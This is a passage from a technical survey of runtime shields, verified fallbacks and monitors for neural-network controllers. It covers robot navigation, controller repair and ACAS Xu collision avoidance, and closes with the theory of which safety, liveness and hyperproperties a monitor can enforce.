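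The safety guarantee is also weaker than in the 2019 work. Shi and colleagues estimate a linear model of how the machine moves, then verify on that model that the fallback keeps the machine safe from every permitted starting state. They choose the monitor's threshold by running simulations with different values, looking for one that leads to no violations and few unnecessary interventions. This procedure doesn't ensure that the monitor switches while the machine is still in a state from which the fallback is safe.

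In tests, the hybrid had no violations in 1,000 runs of each system, compared with an average of 79 for the networks alone. When the researchers replaced the tuned thresholds for switching to the verified fallback with random ones, violations rose to 117 per 1,000 runs, more than with no fallback at all.

### A small verified module behind a large model

Both tools are designed for controllers that receive a short list of numbers. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) applies the idea to robots that interpret images and follow instructions in everyday language. These robots rely on foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of text and images and are far too big to verify.

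Their design, FEARL, splits the policy in two. A large model condenses the image and the instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1, called the context. A small network with two layers of 32 units takes the context and readings from safety sensors, such as distances to nearby obstacles, and chooses the action. The researchers verify only this small network. They require it to satisfy the safety rules for every possible context, so the proof holds even if the large model misreads the scene.

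The small network doesn't pass this test everywhere. The verifier therefore divides its possible inputs into a certified region, where it obeys the rules, and the rest. At run time the robot carries out actions from the certified region unchecked, and a shield checks the others and replaces any that break a rule. Corsi and colleagues tested four settings in simulation:

| Setting | Success without shield | Success with shield | Violations without shield | Steps overridden | Inputs certified |
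|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground (a simple 2D arena) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.09% | 99.4% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0.12% | 78.9% |
| Indoor robot, ready-made model | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 1.13% | 91.2% |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0.74% | 82.7% |

With the shield on, there were no violations in any setting. The share of performance kept can't be calculated because there is no figure for a program alone, but the drop in success rate can. It was small in three settings and large in the one in the third row, where overriding about one step in 90 lowered the robot's success rate by nearly 12 percentage points.

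A likely explanation is that the robot got stuck. An indoor run ends when the robot reaches its goal, hits something or uses up 500 steps. If the violation figures count runs that ended in a collision, the share of runs that ran out of steps rose from about 17% to 32%. The shield replaces an action that breaks a rule with one that doesn't, but it doesn't plan another route to the goal. The network may then propose the same blocked move again.

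The certified share of inputs was a poor predictor of this loss of performance. The ready-made model had a larger certified region than the custom one, yet the shield overrode it nine times as often. The loss depends on how often the robot encounters uncertified inputs and whether it proposes unsafe actions there.

Corsi and colleagues also tried a version of the indoor system on a physical robot. The robot reached its goal in 11 of 18 runs (61.1%) both with and without the shield. It collided in 5 runs (27.8%) without the shield and in none with it. So the shield seems to have turned collisions into harmless failures, without adding any successes. It intervened in 7.8% of steps, about seven times as often as in the worst simulated setting, with no visible drop in the success rate. However, each run accounts for 5.6 percentage points, so a loss as large as the one in simulation would have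 been only two runs and could easily have gone unnoticed.

### What the FEARL bounds guarantee

Corsi and colleagues prove a limit on how much performance the shield can cost. Let J be the average total reward per run. Then

J(with shield) ≥ J(without shield) − T·d·μ·R

Here T is the number of steps in a run, μ is the uncertified fraction of inputs, and R is the highest possible total reward. The factor d measures how unevenly the robot visits the possible inputs. It is 1, the most favourable value, if the robot visits them all equally often, and higher otherwise.

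The bound relies on the shield being able to change actions only in the uncertified region. The robot spends at most a fraction d·μ of its steps there, or T·d·μ steps per run, and the proof limits the loss from each of those steps to at most R.

For the indoor robot with the ready-made model, T is 500 and μ is 0.088. Even with d = 1, the bound allows a loss of 44 times the highest possible reward. The robot earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.01 per step and 0.2 for a collision, so its total always lies between about −5 and 1. It can't lose 44 points, so the bound is uninformative. The bound is 105 times the highest reward for the custom indoor model, and still 7 times for the outdoor robot's 40-step runs. In a run of 500 steps, the uncertified region would have to shrink below 0.2% of inputs before the bound could rule out losing the whole reward. In the playground it is 0.6%.

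The safety guarantee has a similar weakness. The verifier tests samples from each region rather than proving that every certified input is safe. In the simulated settings, these tests give 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region breaks a rule. The shield doesn't check actions in that region, so some violations could get through. For the ready-made model with d = 1, the researchers' formula limits unsafe actions to about 0.46% of steps, which would still allow two in every 500-step run. No violations occurred in the experiments, but the theory doesn't guarantee that result.

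The rules also concern single actions. One forbids the indoor robot to drive forward or turn left when the three leftmost distance readings are all 0.2 metres or less, and another forbids it to drive forward or turn right when the three rightmost readings are. The robot has only these three actions, so if obstacles are close on both sides, every action breaks a rule. FEARL's rules don't exclude such dead ends, whereas a recoverable set excludes them by definition.

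In these experiments, a shield could close the gap that the sampling leaves by checking the rules at every step, which would take only a few comparisons. Corsi and colleagues prefer to check selectively because finding a safe substitute action can be slow when actions vary continuously and several rules apply at once. Excluding dead ends would take more work because it requires modeling how the robot moves and proving that a way out always exists.

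### Repairing the controller before it runs

A shield corrects the same mistake every time the controller makes it. Engineers can instead find the mistakes in advance and correct the controller itself. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* does this for controllers that divide the state space into small cells and assign one action to each cell.

Its procedure, ReachECO, computes every state the machine could reach, one step at a time. If any are unsafe, it searches for different actions in the cells just before them. If no action helps, failure was already unavoidable at that point, so the procedure goes back another step and tries again. Once it can avoid each failure separately, it searches for a single assignment of actions to cells that avoids them all, and then verifies the changed controller again.

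In a cruise-control task, where a car must not run into the vehicle ahead, five learned controllers collided in 12% to 33% of test runs before repair and in none afterward. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Much of the gain probably comes from avoiding the large penalty for collisions, so safety and performance did not conflict in this task.

In a spacecraft docking task, the reward of two controllers didn't change and that of the third rose slightly. The third needed the most repairs, but these affected fewer than one in 100,000 of its cells. Certifying each controller took between 15 minutes and just over an hour. No entry in a 2025 verification contest could certify the standard version of this task over its whole starting region, although those entries had to verify a conventional network.

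In a third task, steering a car past two obstacles, the original controller had no failures in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier found a possible failure after three time steps. The repair changed 39 cells in 42 seconds. Test runs almost never visited some of these cells, so the changes may have removed a rare danger or only compensated for the verifier's overestimate of where the car could go.

For cruise control, the proof shows that the repaired controller never causes a collision from any state in the starting region, however long it runs. For docking, the guarantee holds until the spacecraft has docked. The proof also covers the time between control steps, which makes it much stronger than FEARL's certificate. But the three systems have only two to four state variables, and the paper names higher-dimensional systems as the most important remaining challenge. The method also needs a controller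 built from cells. Large models with camera input aren't built this way, so a shield is still the more realistic choice for them.

### Training the network with its shield

The network can also train with the shield on, and may then find a fast way to do the task without triggering the shield.

Oh (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that a shield need not lower the performance that training eventually reaches, provided it is permissive enough. The optimal policy with the shield on earns as much reward in the long run as the best safe policy without one. In experiments on a standard set of simulated tasks, the shielded agents caused no safety violations during training and by the end performed as well as the unshielded ones or better.

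The theorem compares the hybrid with the best safe policy. An unshielded network may outperform that policy by taking risks, and no correct shield can preserve those gains. So if the hybrid keeps little of the network's performance, the shield may be too strict, or the network may have done better only by acting unsafely. The theorem also depends on a permissive shield, which is hard to build, as Clement and colleagues' certificate for the balanced pole showed.

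Practical training algorithms also face a problem that *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls action aliasing. A shield that replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one can turn many different proposals into the same action. When the rover from the earlier sections was 15 metres from an obstacle, its filter allowed no acceleration above −2.5 m/s². Proposals of −2, 0 and 2 m/s² would all become −2.5 and earn the same reward, so the network couldn't learn from the reward that −2 was closest to safe.

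Small changes to the training method help. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares several shields during training. On tasks where the best action was safe anyway, agents with unmodified shields performed worse than agents trained without any. After the researchers added a regularisation term to the training objective, agents with a projection shield matched the unshielded ones. Results for other shields were mixed. One variant matched unshielded training on a quadrotor, but the same kind of variant could stall learning on an energy-management task, where some of the most rewarding actions are unsafe.

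The benefit is clearer on small grid worlds. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, shielded agents that had to avoid slipping into lava earned high rewards early in training, with only a few violations. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, so its score alone would not have revealed that it kept falling into the lava throughout training.

### When the intervention rate predicts the cost

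Researchers often report the intervention rate as evidence that a shield costs little. The two are connected by a simple identity:

performance lost per run = steps per run × intervention rate × average loss per intervention

A rate of zero therefore means no loss. When the rate is above zero, it predicts the loss only if the other two factors stay about the same.

The number of steps per run explains some of the odd results. FEARL's shield overrode the outdoor robot six times as often per step as the indoor robot with the custom model, but success fell by similar amounts, 2.4 and 1.8 points. Outdoor runs last at most 40 steps and indoor runs 500, so the shield intervened at most 0.3 times per outdoor run and 0.6 times per indoor run with the custom model, compared with almost six times for the ready-made model that lost 12 points. An Aegis run has 5,000 steps, but the network takes only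 about 13 to settle the machine. Nearly all the steps counted in the intervention rate come after the part of the run that the performance measure covers, so the rate looks negligible even if the shield intervenes at the worst moments.

The loss per intervention varies even more, since it depends on what the shield does when it takes over. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compares fallbacks for a robot arm while keeping the monitor's test and safety margin fixed. A fallback that moved the arm back from the hazard preserved substantially more task success than one that held it still. Fallbacks that changed the action as little as possible were considerably more dangerous and had no measurable gain in success, perhaps because they kept the arm close to the limit.

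Frequent overrides can also have little effect on performance if each correction is slight, or can even improve it if the controller was already doing badly. In *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026), a pilot and an automatic assistant steer together, and a safety filter limits the assistant. When the researchers introduced faults, the filter was active 67% to 100% of the time, yet the tracking error stayed within 14% of what the pilot achieved alone. In the worst case, the faulty assistant would have increased the error by 77% without the filter, but because the filter replaced its bad actions, the error was 13% lower than the pilot's own.

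How often a filter intervenes may also depend on how the test is set up. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes a filter that keeps a remotely operated robot away from the wrong switch. In every attempt, the operator approached the wrong switch on purpose. The filter modified 8.45% of the operator's commands in one layout and 26.78% in another. The researchers caution that these percentages measure how often the filter acts, not how hard the task is.

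The intervention rate is most informative when researchers compare different rules on the same task. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) makes this comparison for AI agents that use software tools, though without a verified core. Across nine rules for when to override the agent, those that intervened more often tended to perform worse (correlation −0.77). One controller that could override the agent throughout a task intervened at a rate of 93% and lowered the score by 0.07. With an added rule for when to stop intervening, its rate fell to 23% and the score rose to 0.03 above that of the unmodified agent. The researchers don't claim, however, that frequency alone explains the differences.

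To measure how much the shield reduces performance, engineers can run the network in simulation with and without it from the same starting states. They can then separate the runs in which the network alone caused a violation from those it completed safely. Any performance lost in the second group comes from unnecessary intervention, and a more permissive monitor or a better fallback might recover it.

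## Which design works best for aircraft collision avoidance?

Researchers have tried all the main approaches on one task, steering drones away from other aircraft. They have verified the neural networks directly, corrected their outputs at run time, added a store of corrections, and replaced them with an exact program. The exact program does best by most measures. It can replace the networks because they approximate a table that already lists an advisory for every situation on a fixed grid.

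### The tables

The system is ACAS Xu, the drone version of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X. Once a second it gives the drone one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees a second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees a second). It chooses based on the previous advisory and six measurements: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, and the time until they are at the same altitude.

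Engineers computed the advisories in advance. They modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities, and calculated the expected cost of every advisory in every state. The results are stored in five tables, one for each previous advisory. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) reports that each table covers 41 distances, 39 values for each angle, 12 for each speed and 10 for the time, which makes almost 90 million states. With a cost for each of the five advisories in every state, a table takes up 944 MB.

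All five tables need about 4.7 GB. A current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

### What Reluplex proved about the networks

To save memory, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the tables, one for each combination of previous advisory (five options) and time (nine values). Each network has 300 ReLU units and five outputs, which estimate the scores of the five advisories. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) gives their total size as 2.4 MB.

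*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a verifier that could handle these networks, which were about ten times larger than any earlier tools had verified. The verifier searches for an input that breaks a given property. It describes the network with linear equations and one on-off condition for each ReLU, and starts from values that may violate some of them. It then corrects the values one at a time, using an extension of the simplex algorithm for linear programming (unrelated to the Simplex architecture). It splits the problem into on and off cases only for units it can't settle this way. If no consistent set of values exists, the property holds.

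Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never if the intruder is close and on a collision course. Boniol and colleagues point out that Katz's team verified its ten properties on only a small subset of the 45 networks.

A property of this kind covers only one advisory, not the flight that follows. Under one of the ten, the network must not output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and flying towards the drone, with both aircraft travelling at 960 feet per second or more. The two aircraft would meet in less than a second, and in that time even a strong turn would move the drone only about 20 feet sideways. A network can therefore satisfy the property and still be unable to prevent the collision.

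Some of the networks violate some of the properties. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by adding a final layer that works like a shield. If the network's ranking of the advisories breaks a property, the layer changes the ranking, keeping the network's top choice whenever the properties allow it. The layer can enforce nine of the ten properties, and it added less than a millisecond of computing time across three test problems. However, it enforces only what the properties specify. In the head-on example, the property rules out "clear of conflict" but doesn't specify which way to turn, so that choice still depends on the network's training.

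### Why average accuracy is misleading

Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks, one for each table, with the tables themselves. The networks matched the table's advisory in 92% to 99% of the states where that advisory is "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of the states that require a manoeuvre.

Average accuracy hides this weakness because most states don't require a manoeuvre. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) reports that 95% of the advisories at distances above 10,000 feet are clear of conflict. If the same were true of a whole table, a program that always output clear of conflict would be 95% accurate without ever advising a manoeuvre. One of the five networks, which matches 97.8% of clear-of-conflict states and 57.4% of the others, would average 95.7%.

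The errors are concentrated where the table's advisory changes between neighbouring states. Far from other aircraft, large regions share one advisory, which is easy for a network to learn. At close range, a small change in angle can change the advisory from strong left to strong right.

Not every mismatch is dangerous. A weak left turn instead of a strong one may still avoid the intruder, and Damour and colleagues note that at very short range the table's scores for different advisories are nearly equal. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to the networks, because they may have learned from a different version of the tables. Katz and colleagues describe the networks as an early prototype, while Boniol and colleagues describe their tables as certified. A difference in versions probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because Damour and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks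 they trained themselves.

### Safety nets

Damour and colleagues keep the networks but store the table's advisories for situations where the networks go wrong. They call this store a safety net. Engineers build and use it as follows:

1. They divide the possible situations into boxes whose corners are neighbouring points in the table.
2. For each box, they list the advisories that the table gives at the corners.
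3. A verifier checks whether the network could output any other advisory anywhere in the box.
4. If it could, or if the verifier can't rule this out, they add the box and its table entries to the store.
5. At run time, the system looks for the current situation in the store. If it finds a matching box, it uses the table's advisory, and otherwise it runs the network.

The store and the lookup form the checked core. Unlike the Simplex proof, this guarantee depends on the particular network, so if developers retrain the network, they have to check every box again and build a new store.

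Damour and colleagues tested this for aircraft at the same altitude and at one fixed pair of speeds, which left 304,000 boxes. A fast but approximate verifier settled about 78% of them in roughly 15 minutes. Slower tools, including Reluplex, took at least two more days on the rest. The table gives the results for two network designs.

| Network design | Agreement with the table | Agreement at short range | Boxes stored | Reported total size |
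|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal layers of 50 units | 95.4% | 71.5% | 6,912 (2.3%) | 122.7 MB |
| Narrowing layers, starting at 128 units | 95.8% | 75.6% | 1,664 (0.5%) | 217.8 MB |

The more accurate network needed a smaller store but was itself larger. The store accounts for only 0.16 MB of the first total and 0.04 MB of the second. The network sizes look far too high, because they work out at about 171 bytes per parameter. At the standard four bytes per parameter, the first set of networks would take up about 3 MB.

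The store would also be much larger in a complete system. Fixing the speeds reduced the number of boxes by a factor of 121. If the networks made mistakes equally often at other speeds, the store for the first design would grow to about 20 MB for level flight alone. Boniol and colleagues cite a later estimate of at least 65 MB for each of the five tables, even with one variable fixed.

### Continuous regions and grid points

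Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for HCAS, which advises on turning, and VCAS, which advises on climbing and descending. Both are simplified, open-source systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X. Their method is simpler than the one with boxes. They run the network at every point in the table and store each point where its advisory is wrong. They also train the networks on every point they will later check, which is normally bad practice but acceptable here because the networks only have to memorise a finite table.

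| System | Networks | Average share of points the networks get right | Size of networks | Size of store | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 40 | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| VCAS | 9 | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

(A MiB is about 1.05 MB.)

A check at grid points doesn't cover the situations between them. Suppose the table has entries for an intruder at 1,000 feet and at 2,000 feet, both giving a strong left turn. A network could match both entries and still output a strong right turn at 1,500 feet. Damour and colleagues' verifier would detect the right turn because it covers the whole box.

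Christensen and colleagues avoid the problem by rounding each measurement to the nearest grid point before the system uses it. The network then never receives an input between grid points, such as 1,500 feet, so a finite number of checks covers every possible input. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* uses the same approach to verify the ACAS Xu networks. This method needs no special verifier and works for any kind of network, as long as the grid is small enough to check point by point.

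The rounding is part of the controller, so the guarantee applies only if the drone's software rounds in the same way. Rounding can also change the controller's advisory because, according to Christensen and colleagues, the original tables interpolate between the scores of neighbouring points instead of using the nearest point.

The guarantee for boxes is also looser in what it allows within a box. If the corners of a box include both clear of conflict and weak left, the network may output either one anywhere in the box, even close to a corner where the table gives the other. About 87% of the boxes have only one advisory, so this looseness is limited to the boundaries between advisories. It may also help explain why only 2.3% of boxes failed for a network that disagreed with the table at 4.6% of points.

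Both of Christensen and colleagues' safety nets take up more memory than a plain list of the advisories they reproduce. The list doesn't need to store coordinates, because an advisory's position identifies its situation. HCAS has about 2.15 million grid points, so a list with one byte per advisory would take 2.1 MiB, less than half the size of its safety net. For VCAS, with 36.5 million points, the list would take 35 MiB instead of 223 MiB. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB, but packing two advisories into each byte would reduce the list to 17 MiB. The savings they report are relative to the 4 GiB needed for the full ACAS Xu tables, which cover many more situations and store a score for every advisory.

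### Binary decision diagrams

Boniol and colleagues replace the networks with binary decision diagrams, which reproduce the table's advisories exactly. A binary decision diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests in which identical parts appear only once.

Suppose a drone should turn if the intruder is close and is either ahead or approaching. A full decision tree that checks all three conditions on every path needs seven tests. A decision diagram merges the tree's identical parts, so it needs four tests if it asks "is it ahead?" first and "is it close?" second. It needs only three if it starts with "is it close?", because a "no" means the drone need not turn, whatever the other answers are. The order of the tests therefore affects the diagram's size but not its answers.

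For ACAS Xu, each test checks one bit of a measurement. Boniol and colleagues number the grid values along each measurement and write each number in binary, which takes 30 bits for a complete state. They use Gray code, a form of binary in which consecutive numbers differ in only one bit. For example, 3 and 4 are 011 and 100 in ordinary binary, but 010 and 110 in Gray code. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so Gray code makes it easier to merge parts of the diagram. In one table, a better bit order reduced the diagram from 902,180 tests to 483,638.

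The researchers converted the diagrams into about 1.5 million lines of C code and checked it against every entry in the tables. The code is far too long for anyone to read, but the check covers every possible grid point, so nobody needs to read it. The table compares the alternatives using Boniol and colleagues' figures.

| Representation | Memory per table | Average time on a desktop computer | Matches every table advisory |
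|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 944 MB | 123 microseconds | Yes |
| Neural networks | 0.5 MB | 1.6 microseconds | No |
| Networks with safety net | At least 65 MB | Not measured | Yes |
| Binary decision diagram | 1.8–2.8 MB | 0.45 microseconds | Yes |

Most of the original table's 944 MB is scores, which the diagrams leave out. A plain list of advisories, with one byte for each state, would take about 90 MB per table. The diagrams are still 30 to 50 times smaller than such a list.

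On four small computers of the kind a drone might carry, the diagrams took 3 to 7 microseconds on average and the networks took 72 to 514. The difference matters little for a system that gives one advisory a second. On the slowest computer, the diagrams took under 6 milliseconds at worst, and the networks took 16.

The diagrams also make verification straightforward. To check a property, a program combines a diagram of the situations the property covers with a diagram of the states that receive a forbidden advisory. Any state in both is a counterexample, and if there are none, the property holds. The method can also handle properties that compare two measurements. For example, Boniol and colleagues proved that the advisory is "clear of conflict" if the intruder is approaching from behind, within certain limits of distance and angle, and is no faster than the drone.

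The researchers checked the ten properties from the Reluplex work. Six held for every table they applied to, and four failed for at least two tables. The counterexamples also occur in the original tables, so they aren't errors in the diagrams. At least one property limits a score. The diagrams don't store scores, so the researchers must have restated that property, and its result may depend on how they did so. Still, engineers who treat both the tables and the properties as correct have a conflict to resolve. A run-time layer that enforced one of the failing properties would overrule the table in some states.

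### Why the replacement loses no accuracy

Full distillation usually loses performance because the program has to capture something only the network has learned. In ACAS Xu, the tables came first, and the networks are compressed, imperfect copies of them. If the aim is to reproduce the tables, the networks have no additional skill for the program to lose.

The tables also specify the required advisory at every grid point, so a computer can compare a replacement with them point by point. No comparable table exists for a delivery robot's policy or one that works from camera images, so the ACAS Xu result is weak evidence that engineers could distil such policies without loss.

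If a drone meets several aircraft at once, ACAS Xu combines the scores from each encounter to choose an advisory. The diagrams can't do this because they store only the best advisory for one intruder. Leino and colleagues describe how the system can also use scores when the sensors are uncertain, by averaging them over the states the drone might be in and giving more weight to the likelier ones. Boniol and colleagues estimate that storing the best advisory's score would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. The original networks estimate all five scores in 2.4 MB, which is an advantage if approximate scores are good enough.

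Copying the tables exactly may not always be the best aim. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which the networks performed better than the tables and alerted the drone earlier. A safety net or decision diagram would remove any such improvement along with the networks' errors.

### Agreement with the table and actual collisions

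Even perfect agreement with the tables doesn't prove that aircraft will never collide, because a proof has to cover the whole encounter, including how both aircraft move after each advisory.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) attempted such a proof for the 45 networks. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns, constant speeds and an intruder that flies straight. They defined a collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude, and checked for collisions once a second.

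Their method rounds the state before the network receives it and works backwards from every possible collision. For each second it steps back, it finds the earlier states from which the network's advisory would have led to the current one. If the search reaches a state where the aircraft are still out of range, the rounded system is unsafe. The researchers then replay that encounter with the original networks, without rounding.

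They usually found a real collision within a minute. In one case, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back into danger. In another, a slow drone began to turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but it was too late to avoid the collision.

Random testing found far fewer of these failures. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and 0.07 when their altitudes were converging. Even in 150 million simulated encounters with converging altitudes, the drone flew no faster than 343 feet per second in any collision, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

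Bak and Tran proved that the rounded system is safe if the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) proved that networks for two simpler systems, HCAS and VCAS, avoid collisions under stated assumptions.

Bak and Tran tested the networks but not the tables, so it isn't clear how many of these collisions the tables would have prevented. A safety net or a decision diagram can correct only the mistakes the networks introduced. No table could prevent every collision, because a faster intruder trying to hit the drone could succeed whatever the drone did.

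Bak and Tran's method only requires running the controller, so engineers could probably apply it to the decision diagrams too. Boniol and colleagues' proofs cover individual advisories, not whole encounters.

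## Which properties can a monitor not guarantee?

The checked cores described so far all enforce the same kind of requirement, that something bad never happens. This limit is partly logical, because a monitor observes a single run of a system and must decide on each action without information about what comes next. It therefore cannot enforce some requirements, however well engineers build it.

### Safety and liveness

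*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the standard definitions. It treats a run as an infinite sequence of states (a run that ends repeats its last state forever) and a property P as a set of runs.

- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that nothing can put right. For every run σ not in P, there is a number i such that the first i states of σ, followed by any continuation at all, give a run outside P.
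- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning can still turn out well. For every finite sequence α, there is a continuation β such that α followed by β is in P.

The delivery robot can't undo hitting a person, but a late parcel can still arrive.

Many requirements are neither pure safety properties nor pure liveness properties. For example, "Deliver the parcel without hitting anyone" combines a liveness property (delivering the parcel) with a safety property (not hitting anyone). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

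Safety and liveness properties also need different proofs. A safety proof uses an invariant, as the Simplex induction does. A liveness proof needs a quantity that keeps falling and can't fall forever, such as the number of metres left to the customer's door. The proof for a hybrid must hold for any action the network outputs, so only the checked core can guarantee that the distance keeps falling.

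### Monitors that stop a program

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that check each step of a program just before it happens and halt the program if the step would break a policy. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. In outline, the argument is:

1. The monitor sees only the current run, so the policy has to accept or reject each run by itself.
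2. The monitor can't see the future. If the run so far already breaks the policy, the monitor has to halt the program, even if later steps might have put things right, because the program could stop before it reaches them.
3. If the monitor rejects a run, it does so after a finite number of steps.

A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property. For example, once a customer has paid, a monitor can prevent a seller's software from doing anything except delivering the service, but it can't make the software deliver, because the software can stop.

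Halting too often never violates a safety property, so a shield that always brakes is safe but useless. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, exclude such shields by requiring a monitor to be transparent as well as sound. A sound monitor ensures that every run obeys the policy, and a transparent one doesn't change runs that would have obeyed it anyway. The shield that always brakes is sound but not transparent. But transparency doesn't make the robot useful either, because a transparent shield won't intervene if the network keeps the robot in the depot.

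### Holding actions back

Ligatti and colleagues showed that a monitor can enforce more properties if it can suppress and insert actions, and they call such a monitor an edit automaton. Suppose every payment a program makes must eventually have a matching confirmation. The monitor can intercept a payment, report to the program that it went through, and wait. It releases both actions if the program then issues the confirmation, and otherwise the payment is never made.

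This works for what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. An infinite run obeys such a property exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings also obey it. The monitor releases actions each time the run so far obeys the property. The class includes every safety property and some liveness properties, such as "a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit".

A monitor that holds back a program's actions until they satisfy a rule can enforce some liveness properties but not others. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens. If it always opens the next file before closing the last one, it obeys the rule, but some file is always open, so the monitor can never safely release the actions it is holding.

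The method also requires actions that the monitor can convincingly fake. It can't, for example, pretend to send an email and then supply the reply. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, analyses monitors that approve irreversible actions by AI agents and proves that they can enforce strictly fewer policies than edit automata. In the payment example, the monitor can't reverse a payment after allowing it, and if it blocks the payment, it may disrupt a run in which the confirmation would have followed. Allowing the monitor to substitute another action doesn't let it enforce any more policies.

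### Machines that can't pause

Most actions of a physical machine are irreversible in this sense. A monitor can't hold back a steering command for three seconds and then replay it, because the car will have moved. It also can't stop the machine instantly, as an operating system can halt a program, so it has to act before the machine leaves its winning region.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates events that a software monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" because it can block the login. It can't enforce "every request leads to a delivery within three time units". After three clock ticks without a delivery, the system still obeys the policy, so the monitor has no reason to halt it. The fourth tick breaks the policy, and the monitor can't prevent it because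 clock ticks are events that it can only observe.

Both policies are safety properties in the ordinary sense. Basin and colleagues give an exact condition for when a monitor that can only halt the system can enforce a policy. It adds the requirement that an event the monitor can observe but not prevent must never cause a violation. Schneider had already noted that a monitor can enforce a deadline measured in program steps but not one measured in seconds, because halting the program stops the steps but not the clock.

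A fallback that can only brake doesn't help meet a deadline such as "arrive within ten minutes". But if the fallback can drive the whole route at 1.5 m/s and the customer is 600 metres away, it needs 400 seconds. The monitor can then leave the network in charge for 200 seconds, even if the network makes no progress, provided the vehicle doesn't get further away.

However, if people can block the robot's path indefinitely, no controller can guarantee both that the robot arrives on time and that it never hits anyone. Engineers have to add an assumption, for example that people block the robot for at most 100 seconds in total. The fallback must then take over after 100 seconds instead of 200. A fully verified program would need the same kind of assumption.

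### Requirements that compare several runs

Suppose a program must reveal nothing about a secret bit, and it outputs 1. It may always output 1, or it may have output the secret. Nobody can tell from this run alone, because the answer depends on what the program would have done if the secret had been 0.

Clarkson and Schneider named this kind of requirement in *Hyperproperties* (2009). A property is a set of permitted runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, each described by all its possible runs. A limit on an average can also be a hyperproperty. A monitor can check whether the mean response time within one run is below a second, but if the limit applies to the mean over all runs, a slow run may be acceptable because the others are fast.

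Blocking actions can't violate a safety property, but it can violate a hyperproperty, which is a requirement on the whole set of a system's possible runs. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or the secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it meets the requirement that they don't depend on the secret. If the first two choices are removed, the program always outputs the secret. A shield that restricts a network's choices could cause a leak in the same way. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) points out that an attacker may learn something even from the fact that the system was shut down.

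Coenen and colleagues show that monitors can enforce some hyperproperties if they see a fixed number of runs side by side. One of their examples is a service that helps two people sign contracts. If Bob could obtain Alice's signature at some point, Alice must be able to obtain Bob's at the same point in any run with the same history. Coenen and colleagues also prove that when an unlimited number of runs come one after another, the problem is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can solve every case.

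A monitor that observes one run at a time can still enforce a stricter rule that implies secrecy. Schneider's example is a rule that forbids a program from sending any message after reading a file. But the monitor then also blocks messages that would have revealed nothing.

### What remains unproved about the network

A checked core keeps the network within a permitted region but guarantees nothing about what the network does there. At least four kinds of failure are still possible for the delivery robot with the 3.8-metre rule.

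The network may make poor decisions, such as taking the longest route or delivering to the wrong address, without coming near anyone. Manganaris and colleagues list known reasons learned policies fail, including situations unlike those in training and rewards that don't capture what the designers wanted. A shield corrects such failures only when they lead to a specified violation.

The robot may also treat people unfairly. If it regularly serves one neighbourhood last, each delivery may look fine on its own, so detecting the unfairness requires comparing many deliveries.

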